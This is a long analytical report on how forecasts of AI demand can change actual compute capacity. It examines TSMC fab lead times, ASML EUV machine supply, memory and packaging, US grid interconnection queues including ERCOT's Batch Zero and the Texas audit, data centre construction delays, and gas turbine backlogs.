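Most of these intervals are shorter than the two to three years that Wei gives for construction alone. If his figure holds for both Tainan factories, work must have begun on the earlier one between January 2024 and June 2025, and on the later one between January 2025 and June 2026, months before the announcement.

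Either TSMC now builds much faster than Wei says is possible, or it had done much of the work before it announced anything. The second explanation fits the rest of the evidence better. The Arizona building was already complete in April, and in Japan, TSMC chose 3-nanometre technology for a factory it was already planning. On its January 2026 call, TSMC said that it was already bringing forward the schedules of existing factories and that it starts talking to customers at least two to three years ahead, according to a copy on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. TSMC also gave the same number of advanced factories planned for Taiwan, 13, in both July and October, so the further Tainan factory may already have been counted in July, with a different use or a later date.

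If so, the October announcement largely settled what TSMC would make in a building and how soon the company would fill it. Lead times measured from announcements come to about a year and a half, which is too short for a decision to build on an empty site. A factory also needs time to reach full output after volume production begins. By Wei's figures, the further Tainan factory will reach it between early 2029 and mid-2030.

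### ASML's machines

Each of these factories also needs EUV machines. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several aircraft, and rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months. A laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times to make it give off EUV light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss, each with many extremely thin coatings, direct the light onto the wafer. Patel estimates that each machine relies on more than 10,000 suppliers. He thinks many of them have been slow to expand because they don't believe the forecasts of AI demand.

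Patel has estimated how many machines AI needs. A gigawatt of data centre capacity filled with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. The 3-nanometre wafers each pass through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles around 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

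2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines for every gigawatt of chips made per year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion.

In March, Patel put the number of EUV machines in the world at 250 to 300. Making the AI chips for 15 gigawatts, the top of Amodei's range for 2026, would take about 50 of them. The world therefore has enough EUV machines for now to meet demand for AI chips, but most of them are in factories that make chips for phones, PCs and other products. Patel expects ASML's output to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, once AI companies have taken most of the capacity they can get from other buyers.

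Patel's estimate can also be used to check Amodei's longer-range figures. Making chips for 100 gigawatts in 2028 would take 350 machines, and making them for 300 gigawatts in 2029 would take 1,050. Patel expects only about 700 to exist by the end of the decade, so investors who believe in 300 gigawatts could not make it come true with machines like today's. His calculation leaves out improvements in speed, though, and ASML is working towards doubling the power of its light source. If every machine could handle twice as many wafers, 300 gigawatts would need 525 machines, which is still most of the 700 he expects.

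ASML may be able to increase its output faster than Patel thought. In March he expected it to make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 by 2030, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. In July ASML said it could make about 65 of its main type of EUV machine in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass Patel's 2030 figure two years early.

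Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that in October the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still expected supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. He said the company was looking for ways to make more, especially from 2028. He also said customers kept raising their forecasts of the equipment they would need, mainly because of how large and long they expected the AI boom to be. Some already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

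ASML's expansion of its capacity to make EUV machines is a clear case of expectations about AI changing the supply of hardware, but with a delay. Euronext reports that, as of July, customers had already booked nearly all of the expanded capacity through 2027. ASML's plan also allows for Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas. A new chipmaker like this can't avoid the limit, because it also has to buy its EUV machines from ASML.

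In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it arranges machines with suppliers well in advance. In October, according to the transcript from 张, its finance chief again said the company plans in advance but described the supply of equipment as tight.

Extra machines also raise the world's total by a smaller percentage than they raise ASML's annual output, because hundreds are already in use. If ASML makes 110 machines in 2028 instead of 85, the world will have about 535 at the end of that year instead of 510, an increase of 5%.

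### What can respond sooner

AI companies can get more chips without any new buildings if TSMC and the memory makers take capacity from other products. Chiam and colleagues expected phone chips to use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. They calculated that if TSMC gave 5% of those wafers to AI instead, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin chips or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7 AI chips. If it gave 25%, it could make 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

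At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the smaller shift would provide enough wafers for about 0.4 gigawatts and the larger one enough for about 2. AI used 60% of 3-nanometre wafers, so phones used at most 40%, and the shifts would increase AI's supply of these wafers by at most 3% and 17% respectively.

Chiam and colleagues thought phone makers might well give up some wafers, because expensive memory was raising phone prices and reducing sales. TSMC's figures show little sign of a large shift by the autumn. Phone chips fell from 26% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 21% in the third, but total revenue rose by 30%, so revenue from phone chips rose slightly. Phone makers usually buy more in the autumn, and some of their newest chips have moved to TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, so they may still have given up some 3-nanometre wafers.

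It is also unclear how willingly TSMC makes the switch. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC clearly prioritises AI customers over consumer electronics customers. Patel says TSMC would rather supply ordinary data centre processors than AI chips, because it sees that business as steadier. Wei told analysts that TSMC doesn't favour some customers over others.

Google's experience suggests that TSMC could do little for a customer that asked late. According to Patel, Google realised towards the end of 2025 that it needed far more chips, but TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026. Nvidia had committed much earlier to orders it could not cancel. Even the extra 5 to 10% could have come from another customer's share, without increasing TSMC's total output.

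TSMC can also get more output from its existing factories. Besides converting 5-nanometre machines, it uses spare capacity in one generation to do some of the work of another, and it plans to close two old factories and use the space to support advanced chips. Chiam and colleagues expected its 3-nanometre lines to run at more than 100% of official capacity in the second half of 2026. By then, these measures will offer little room for further increases.

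A packaging shortage is easier to get round because other companies can do the work. Amkor packaged some of Nvidia's H200 chips for China, the Taiwanese company ASE has taken on CoWoS work, and Amazon and Google use Intel's competing process for some of their chips. According to StatementDog, in July TSMC welcomed rival packaging because it helps TSMC sell more wafers.

HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so each bit of HBM produced displaces about three bits of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with the generation introduced in 2026. They calculated that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But at three to one, the same factory space could supply only about a quarter of that demand as HBM. They expected sales to fall by only 10 to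 15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for this.

Prices also discouraged the switch to HBM. HBM used to be much more profitable than ordinary memory, but by March 2026 ordinary memory had become so expensive that it was about as profitable, or more so. To get extra HBM, AI companies would have to pay more than their existing contracts specified, and Chiam and colleagues expected the higher prices to appear mainly in the contracts for 2027. Memory makers are also adding capacity. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of ASML's July earnings call, reports that ASML expected its sales of machines for memory production to grow by more than 75% in 2026. But those machines, like TSMC's, need cleanroom space.

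Memory, like finished chips, can change hands much faster than factories can make more of it. At the end of 2024, Chinese companies bought large stocks of HBM before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that 36% of the world's supply went to buyers other than the four American designers in the fourth quarter, falling to 15% in the next.

Chipmakers could also use older 7-nanometre factories to make AI chips. Patel thinks this might happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but considers it unlikely. A large AI model runs on many chips at once, and sending data between chips is much slower than moving it within one, so splitting the work among more and weaker chips wastes a lot of their computing power. He says Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times faster than the older Hopper chips when users want quick answers, although both come from the same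 generation of manufacturing. Better design can therefore raise the computing power that a wafer yields, so a forecast of total computing power can vary more than a forecast of wafers, at least over the time it takes to design a new chip.

### Changes possible in 6, 18 and 36 months

Suppose a forecast published in December 2026 convinces the whole chip industry that demand for AI chips will be much higher than it had thought. How much could this raise chip output? The figures here are rough and assume that nothing outside the industry limits production.

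Over the next six months, deliveries could rise by perhaps 2 to 4%. A chip takes about 16 weeks to make and ship, so only wafers started in the first 10 of the 26 weeks can become chips delivered in time. If TSMC immediately started making 10% more wafers for AI, six-month deliveries would increase by about 4%, provided there was enough memory for the extra chips. Even 10% would be ambitious, since it is the most that TSMC offered Google for a whole year.

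By the middle of 2028, 18 months after its publication, the forecast could have raised yearly output by 10 to 20%. TSMC has already decided to build the new factories in Tainan and Arizona, which should be producing by then, but the forecast could prompt it to fill them sooner, convert more machines and give AI companies more of the wafers now going to other products. If the model in Chiam and colleagues' article is right, only 14% of 3-nanometre wafers will go to products other than AI in 2027, so redirecting all of them would increase AI's supply by just 16%. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, which leaves some room for a further increase. Packaging could probably keep up, given how fast it grew in 2024, but memory might not.

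AI chip output could be about a quarter higher by the end of 2029. A factory that TSMC decided on in December 2026 would have only just started volume production by then, so most of the increase would have to come from buildings TSMC already had under way. The number of machines to fill them could change more. If ASML raised its output by 30% in both 2028 and 2029 instead of keeping it at 85 machines a year, the world would have about 14% more EUV machines by the end of 2029. If AI chips were using half of all EUV machines by then and got all the extra ones, their output could rise by slightly more than a quarter once the new machines were running.

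A pessimistic forecast could have a larger effect by then, because TSMC can decide to postpone a factory or leave a finished building empty much faster than it can build one. In July 2026 TSMC announced that it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, for four or more factories. When an analyst asked about the schedule, Wei said it would depend on the market.

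## Grid queues and data centre construction

AI chips can't run until someone installs them in a building with enough electricity. In the United States, developers often wait years for a grid connection, but a project can join the waiting list before supplying enough information for a study. The capacity that developers request can therefore double within months while the capacity in operation hardly changes.

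### From press release to running machines

A new site passes through the stages below. They often overlap, since large cloud companies now order transformers well before construction starts. The right-hand column gives rough estimates of how soon a bullish forecast could raise the American total at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Time for a forecast to raise the total |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A developer publishes a plan | Days |
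| Connection request | The developer files with the local utility | Weeks |
| Study | The utility or grid operator works out what the grid would need | Months |
| Signed agreement | The developer accepts the terms and commits money | One to three years |
| Equipment order | The developer pays deposits on transformers, switchgear and cooling | Weeks for orders, over a year for most deliveries |
| Construction | Contractors build and fit out the halls | One to two years |
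| Energised capacity | The site gets its final approval and draws power | Two to four years or more |

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article, that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. They treat a project as past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of land, a power source and permits.

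The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, publishes figures for several of these stages and keeps a list of large users that want to connect. By March 2026 it had approved large users totalling 9,042 megawatts to draw power, and their observed peak consumption was 3,883 megawatts, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). Part of that gap is normal, because new sites fill up gradually. ERCOT had also just received 137 new requests totalling about 140 gigawatts, more than 15 times the total it had approved. Within weeks its list passed 410 gigawatts, so the observed peak was less than 1% of what developers had asked for.

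The grid queue and energised capacity are both measured in gigawatts, and both may be called "data centre capacity", so readers can easily mistake a forecast of one for a forecast of the other.

### Why the queues are slow

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid. Power plants and large users wait in separate queues. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that a power plant goes through a series of studies to establish what new equipment the grid needs and who pays for it. A data centre needs similar studies, because drawing a gigawatt at one point can overload lines many miles away.

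The result of each project's grid study depends on the other projects in the queue. Suppose a line has 500 megawatts to spare and three data centres of 300 megawatts each apply. The first fits, but the second has to wait for a new line. If the first then withdraws, the second fits, and the operator has to redo the studies for the two remaining projects. Speculative projects delay serious ones when they withdraw in this way. The delay also gives serious developers a reason to apply early and in several places, which lengthens the queue.

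Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks power plants waiting to connect to the grid across nearly all of the United States. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's latest report, from July 2026, the median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had applied well over three years earlier. Getting from request to commercial operation took more than five years. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, while developers had withdrawn 75% and 12% was still undecided. Even after signing an agreement, developers withdraw more than 40% of the time.

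According to the data company Interconnection.fyi, developers added 481 gigawatts of proposed plants to the queues in 2025 and withdrew 733 gigawatts, while 50 gigawatts started operating. The new requests reflect what developers expected in 2025, while the plants that opened mostly reflect what they expected around 2020. Proposed gas capacity rose by 86% in a year to 253 gigawatts, but on the usual timetable little of the increase could generate electricity before about 2030.

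The queues shrank from a peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 two years later. Federal reforms that took effect in most regions in 2024 may have helped by pushing weak projects out sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, down from 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

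PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, began studying a group of 306 projects in January 2024. After the first of three rounds, 216 remained, and only 130 entered the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The main studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in the three rounds, or 15 months in total. Developers still had to build their plants after that.

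### Texas and Senate Bill 6

Requests from large users in Texas grew more than sevenfold in 18 months. The figures in the table are from ERCOT, as reported in Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025), RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) and *ERCOT Update* (2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas.

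| Date | Large-user requests | Multiple of record peak demand (85.5 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | 0.7 |
| June 2025 | 156 GW | 1.8 |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | 2.6 |
| April 2026 | 410 GW | 4.8 |
| June 2026 | 474 GW | 5.5 |

About 90% of the June 2026 total came from data centres. Most of these sites will never be built, and Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 of the 410 gigawatts as "phantom" demand. ERCOT counts projects that have not yet given it enough information to begin a review, and developers could file for the same project at several sites. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that ERCOT had designed its process for 40 to 50 projects and received 225 new requests in 2025. Companies added about 23 gigawatts of power plants to the Texas grid across 2024 and 2025, so even the 2024 requests would have been hard to supply.

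In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6 to filter these requests. A developer must document its control of the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study, disclose similar requests made elsewhere and accept terms for cutting its consumption. Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative filings then started to slow, but ERCOT's totals don't show a slowdown, since requests tripled between June 2025 and June 2026. The $100,000 fee is tiny beside the cost of a large data centre, and a speculator hoping to sell a site with a grid connection can easily afford it.

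ERCOT applied a stricter test in July 2026, when it switched from studying requests one at a time to assessing them in groups, the first of which it calls Batch Zero. To join Batch Zero, a project needed an existing study and a technical model of how it would behave on the grid, and most projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt. For a gigawatt, that is $50 million, or about 0.1% of the $50 billion that Dylan Patel estimates the chips would cost. The security would be a minor expense for a large cloud company, though not for a speculator without a customer.

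By late July the list had grown to 498 gigawatts. Of these, 274 had no qualifying study and another 20 had no model, leaving about 205 gigawatts eligible. Some excluded projects may be real but late, and some eligible ones may be speculative. ERCOT (2026) reviewed the first 290 models and found only 18% acceptable as submitted. The eligible projects alone would need more than twice the state's record demand, and nearly 14 times the 15 gigawatts at the top of Amodei's estimate for the whole industry in 2026.

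ERCOT aims to finish the Batch Zero study in April 2027 and will then allocate capacity to projects year by year from 2028 to 2032. A developer who files a request after reading a bullish forecast in December 2026 will have missed Batch Zero. The forecast could therefore enlarge the queue within weeks without adding any energised grid capacity until at least 2028.

After its studies are complete, a site must also be included in a quarterly check of the grid's stability before it can draw power. The deadline was 1 August 2026 for sites due to open in the first quarter of 2027, and 1 November for those due in the second. ERCOT expected six large users totalling 1,959 megawatts to make the first deadline and thought that 17 more, totalling 6,874 megawatts, might make the second. New large sites can therefore add at most about 8.8 gigawatts in Texas in the first half of 2027. In December 2026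 it is too late to add a site of 75 megawatts or more for that period, whatever anyone believes about AI, though smaller sites follow a different process and existing sites can fill their capacity faster.

Officials can still shorten the list. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres going through ERCOT's process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). ERCOT immediately stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to draw power. This held up 17 sites that had finished every other step and should eventually need 6.6 gigawatts in total. ERCOT planned to file its findings on 10 December.

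The research firm BNEF estimated that a Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre load (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Only 6.6 gigawatts were waiting for final approval, so most of the 49.8 gigawatts must belong to projects at earlier stages, which would not have opened soon anyway.

Regulators suspected that much of the queue was speculative, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. If bullish AI forecasts helped fill the queue with doubtful projects, and those projects helped bring about the audit, then the forecasts were partly self-defeating, because they delayed some data centres that were ready to run.

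### Checking demand forecasts against chip supply

Grid operators have to turn these requests into a forecast of electricity demand. In April 2026, ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 368 gigawatts, more than four times the record. Large users accounted for over 250 of those gigawatts, and ERCOT doubted the figure.

Chip supply offers an independent check on forecasts of data centre power demand, because a data centre without chips uses very little power. In *Uncertainty and Upward Bias Are Inherent in Data Center Electricity Demand Projections* (2025), the consultancy London Economics International added up the growth in data centre demand that American grid operators and utilities were forecasting up to 2030. It then compared the total with the power that the world's expected output of AI chips could use. The American forecasts would have required about 90% of the world's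 new chips, although the United States accounted for less than half of chip demand. If the country got half of the chips, the forecasts were too high by a factor of about 1.8.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, which campaigns against new gas plants, commissioned the study and had an interest in showing that utilities were overestimating demand. The method is sound, but its result depends on the forecast of chip output. If chip output by 2030 turned out twice as high as London Economics assumed, the same American demand would take only 45% of it, a quite plausible share. Chipmakers can raise output only slightly within six months but much more over several years, so the check is more reliable for a 2027 demand forecast than for a 2032 one.

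Even on generous assumptions, chipmakers could not soon supply every data centre on the Texas grid operator ERCOT's list. Dylan Patel expects roughly 700 EUV machines by the end of the decade, and by his estimates they could make enough AI chips for about 200 gigawatts of data centres a year if they made nothing else. The data centres on ERCOT's list in June 2026 would need more than two years of that output. But a utility needs to know which of its own applicants are real before it builds a substation, and it can't work that out from chip supply.

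### Building times at three sites

Developers' schedules are often too optimistic even after construction has started. The cloud company Nebius has a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey built by the developer DataOne. In March 2025 DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months, using prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed the work through company statements and satellite images. Late deliveries added two months. The shell went up quickly, but installing the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer. In mid-December about 25 megawatts were running, against 100 promised by the end of the year, and the first 50 were complete in January or February 2026.

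DataOne therefore took 10 to 11 months instead of four, which was still fast compared with the 16 months for the first building at Abilene. A forecaster who relied on the original schedule would have been badly wrong about 2025, and no amount of extra demand for Nebius's chips that autumn could have got the missing chillers installed much sooner.

Core Scientific had similar trouble in Denton, Texas, where it was preparing space for the cloud company CoreWeave. In late 2024 it planned to start delivering capacity at its CoreWeave sites by the middle of 2025. It then expanded the Denton project by 70 megawatts, ran into permit problems and had to redesign parts of the site for Nvidia's newer chips. Its new target was 250 megawatts for CoreWeave by the end of 2025, but it later reported delays from weather and construction. Satellite images from late October showed several Denton buildings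 without chillers, and SemiAnalysis told its clients that the target could not be met.

At a Stargate campus in New Mexico, which STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle, the main obstacles were permits and a gas pipeline. The developers planned to power the campus with on-site gas turbines, split into two groups so that each would stay just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major pollution source. State officials calculated that the groups could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July 2026. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed much cleaner fuel cells, but these also need gas.

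The pipeline was supposed to open in August 2026. In March the state refused to let it cross public land, and in May federal regulators began a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029. On its June earnings call, Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. Oracle knows its own plans better than any outside analyst, but it has customers and shareholders to reassure, and the regulatory filings support the later date.

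Equipment also limits how quickly developers can respond. Most critical electrical items take more than a year to arrive, and some parts for large transformers take three to five. Several big manufacturers have sold their main products three to four years ahead. A new factory takes two to three years to build, and one that Hitachi Energy announced in Virginia in September 2025 should open in 2028. If a developer cancels an order, the manufacturer can give the slot to the next buyer. A moderately gloomy forecast would therefore shorten the waiting list for transformers before it reduced production.

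### Was half of 2026's capacity at risk?

On 1 April 2026 Bloomberg published figures from the research firm Sightline Climate. About 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity were due to open in the United States that year, but Sightline estimated that only about 5 were under construction. Bloomberg linked the slowdown to a fragile supply of electrical parts that depends on China. Within days, other outlets were making the much stronger claim that developers had cancelled half of the year's data centres.

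Sightline had good reason to doubt these sites. Given how long Abilene and the Nebius campus took, a site with no work under way by April had little chance of opening by December. SynMax also expected fewer openings than claimed, estimating about 10 gigawatts for 2026 instead of more than 30. Checking developers' promises against what they are building is also a fair test.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's count was far too low. They estimate from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts of their own sites under construction. They think Sightline mostly tracks well-publicised projects, many by inexperienced developers, and that these are the most likely to be delayed. They also say other trackers misread announcements. For example, Cloudburst announced a 1.2-gigawatt site in San Marcos, Texas, with 50 megawatts due in 2026, but some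 public estimates counted the full 1.2 gigawatts for that year.

Their main evidence is that SemiAnalysis' own forecast has changed little. Over six months, its figure for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build for themselves in North America and by less than 5% for leased ones. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, and the article advertises it repeatedly. A stable forecast can also be wrong. The article counts SemiAnalysis' prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of 2026 as a success, but in June that was still CoreWeave's own target. The Texas pause, which began less than seven weeks after the article appeared, may since have delayed some of the sites in the forecast.

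The disagreement is smaller than it looked in the headlines. Both firms expect many of the projects announced for 2026 to be late. SemiAnalysis left most of them out of its 2026 figure from the start and expects such early-stage projects in 2028 or later. Half of the announced capacity can therefore be delayed while energised capacity stays close to plan.

If SemiAnalysis is right, its small revisions also fit the idea that forecasts have little effect on how much capacity is energised within a year. Over the same months, competition for computing power pushed chip rents up steeply, but expected year-end capacity barely changed, which would make sense if decisions made in 2024 and 2025 had already determined which sites could open. Final figures for 2026 would be better evidence than a forecast.

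### What can shorten the wait

A grid must be able to meet demand in the few hours when it is most strained, usually on very hot or very cold days, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. A data centre that agrees to cut its consumption in those hours (curtailment) can often connect before the operator has built new lines. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption. That equals about 22 hours a year at full power, a small loss if it lets a data centre connect even a year sooner. The estimate leaves out local bottlenecks in the transmission lines, so the real figure is probably lower. ERCOT's new process includes a route for users who accept curtailment.

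Developers can also buy or lease land that already has a grid connection. This gets one company running sooner but creates no new connections, much as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 added no chips to the world's total. It does raise energised capacity if the previous owner would have left the connection unused. Other developers pay for the utility's equipment. Oracle is funding batteries for the Michigan utility DTE, and Meta is paying for a power plant that Entergy will run. Many now build power plants at their own sites to avoid the queue.

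Federal rules on large users are changing too. In October 2025 the government made a proposal that included letting large users build their own connection equipment instead of waiting for the utility, a right that power plants already have. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their terms for data centres and other large users, and gave them 60 days to respond, according to Texas RE's *Large Computational Loads* (2026). ERCOT was not among them, because most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's control.

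After such an order, each operator still has to defend its terms or propose new ones, FERC has to rule on the answer, and utilities have to apply the result. FERC reformed the queues for power plants in 2023, but two years later the median wait for an agreement was still more than three years. A faster study also does not shorten the time needed for transformers and construction. These changes could make forecasts of capacity in 2028 or 2029 more sensitive to what people believe, but they will have little effect on 2027.

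### Local opposition and moratoria

Many of the projects that data centre opponents have defeated had barely started. Developers have withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states. Knuhtsen and colleagues say nearly all of these projects had no equipment on order and no connection agreement, so the defeats removed almost nothing from 2026 capacity. Opposition rarely stops a well-funded project once work is under way, but it can add months of hearings, as it did in New Mexico. Experienced developers hold land in several places and often move to a county with less opposition, which reduces the effect on total national capacity.

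The same article dismissed moratoria, which are temporary bans on new data centres. By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had proposed them, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted them. SemiAnalysis had recorded only early-stage projects in those counties. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, but less than 5 megawatts of data centre capacity was planned there.

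That argument was reasonable in June but looks weaker now. The Texas pause in August applied to one of the country's most important markets and stopped sites that were otherwise ready. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, voted to pause new applications. The news site DCD reported both decisions, the first in *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The Texas order could reduce energised capacity within weeks, while the Loudoun pause mostly affects buildings that would have opened several years later.

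Ireland has had a similar restriction for longer. In 2022 EirGrid, which runs the Irish transmission grid, said it did not expect to connect new data centres in the Dublin area before 2028. In December 2025 the regulator changed the policy to let new centres connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand. But companies with earlier agreements kept building and filling their sites throughout the freeze. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office.

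## Power plants, turbines and on-site generation

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the grid can build a power plant beside the data centre (on-site generation). Utilities also need new plants to supply the sites that do wait. Most of these developers and utilities want gas turbines, and GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the large ones. A large turbine ordered in December 2026 would probably not produce electricity before 2031, but several smaller or less efficient power sources can arrive within about two years.

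### What a new plant needs

A gas turbine works like a jet engine that turns a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, the hot exhaust also makes steam for a second turbine, which gets more electricity from the same gas. A simple-cycle plant has no steam turbine and is quicker to build. Either kind needs a site, an air-pollution permit, a pipeline with enough spare gas, a construction firm and a transformer to raise the voltage. It also needs a grid connection unless it serves only an adjacent data centre.

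GE Vernova (2026) told analysts in July that, after leaving the factory, a large turbine can need another 18 months on site before it runs, compared with about six months for an aeroderivative turbine, which is built around an aircraft engine. The company expects some customers whose large turbines ship in 2030 and 2031 to start them up in 2032 and 2033.

| Source | Rough time from order or decision to power | Basis |
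|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 4½ to 7½ years | Delivery in three to six years, plus up to 18 months on site |
| Refurbished aeroderivative turbine | Just under 2 years | An April 2026 order due by summer 2027, plus about six months |
| Solar with batteries, off the grid | About 2 years | A 2024 engineering estimate |
| Restarted reactor | About 3 years | Owners' plans for two American plants |
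| New small reactor | 5½ years or more | First unit at Darlington, Ontario, approved in 2025 and due in 2030 |
| New large reactor | About 10 years | Vogtle units 3 and 4 in Georgia |

The solar figure comes from researchers at Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids, who studied data centres with their own panels, batteries and backup gas generators. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a steady gigawatt needs at least 4 gigawatts of panels and roughly 100 square kilometres of land, which is easier to find in west Texas than in northern Virginia.

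Restarting a closed nuclear reactor is quicker than building a new one. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, and the owner later set a restart target of 2027. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for Duane Arnold in Iowa, which is planned to restart in early 2029. Together with Palisades in Michigan, these projects total about 2.2 gigawatts. Few other closed American reactors are intact enough to restart.

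Almost every power source also needs transformers. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for large ones and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. GE Vernova found some capacity sooner by buying out its partner in Prolec, a joint venture that had the exclusive right to sell both partners' transformers in North America. GE Vernova's factories in countries such as Turkey and Indonesia could then supply American customers, and they took $800 million of American orders in the first half of 2026. GE Vernova expected deliveries to start bringing in revenue in 2027, with more in 2028. Those factories have limited spare capacity, so some of the extra American supply may mean fewer transformers for buyers elsewhere.

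### Firm orders and reserved slots

In July 2026 GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract. It had been making about 3 gigawatts a quarter and was moving to 5, or 20 a year. At that rate, it would take 5.8 years to fill the contracts. The company plans to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output stays at 24 in 2029, it would fill them in about four years and nine months, in spring 2031. That fits its statement that it was already signing agreements for 2031.

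Only 53 of the 116 gigawatts were firm orders, about two and a half years of work. The other 63 were slot reservations, which customers pay for to hold a place on the production line. In March, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said these customers had often not yet hired a construction firm or secured fuel, and that data centre companies had not necessarily chosen a site. A reservation usually takes 6 to 18 months to become an order.

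Reservations respond to expectations sooner than orders do, but customers often put down a deposit of 20 to 25% of the turbine's price. Wood Mackenzie thinks prices could reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). At that price the deposit would be $120–150 million per gigawatt, two to three times the security that the Texas grid operator asked for in its first batch study. This is enough to deter most speculators, but it is only about 0.3% of the $50 billion that a gigawatt of AI chips costs, so a large cloud company can afford to reserve turbines for data centres it may never build.

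New interest in turbines shows up first in reservations. GE Vernova signed contracts for 20 gigawatts in the second quarter, and Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that customers converted 10 gigawatts of older reservations into orders. Total reservations still rose from 56 to 63 gigawatts, so about 17 of the 20 newly signed gigawatts must have been reservations. Data centres also accounted for a larger share of reservations than of firm orders in March, about a third compared with 10 to 15%.

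GE Vernova repeatedly raised its own forecast of how much it would have under contract by the end of 2026:

| Results published | Signed in the latest quarter | Total under contract | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 24 GW | 83 GW | About 100 GW |
| April 2026 | 21 GW | 100 GW | At least 110 GW |
| July 2026 | 20 GW | 116 GW | At least 125 GW |
| Autumn 2026 | About 11 GW | About 122 GW | At least 130 GW |

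The autumn forecast comes from ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian-language report that also gives 52 gigawatts signed since January. Subtracting the amount signed in the first two quarters leaves 11 gigawatts for the third. The 122 figure is correct only if the company shipped 5 gigawatts as planned.

The forecast for contracts rose by about 30% in less than a year, but the plan for output in late 2026 did not change. By December 2025, GE Vernova had already set its target of 20 gigawatts a year. Strong demand in 2026 affected its plans for the end of the decade instead, and in July it announced the increase to 30 gigawatts in 2030.

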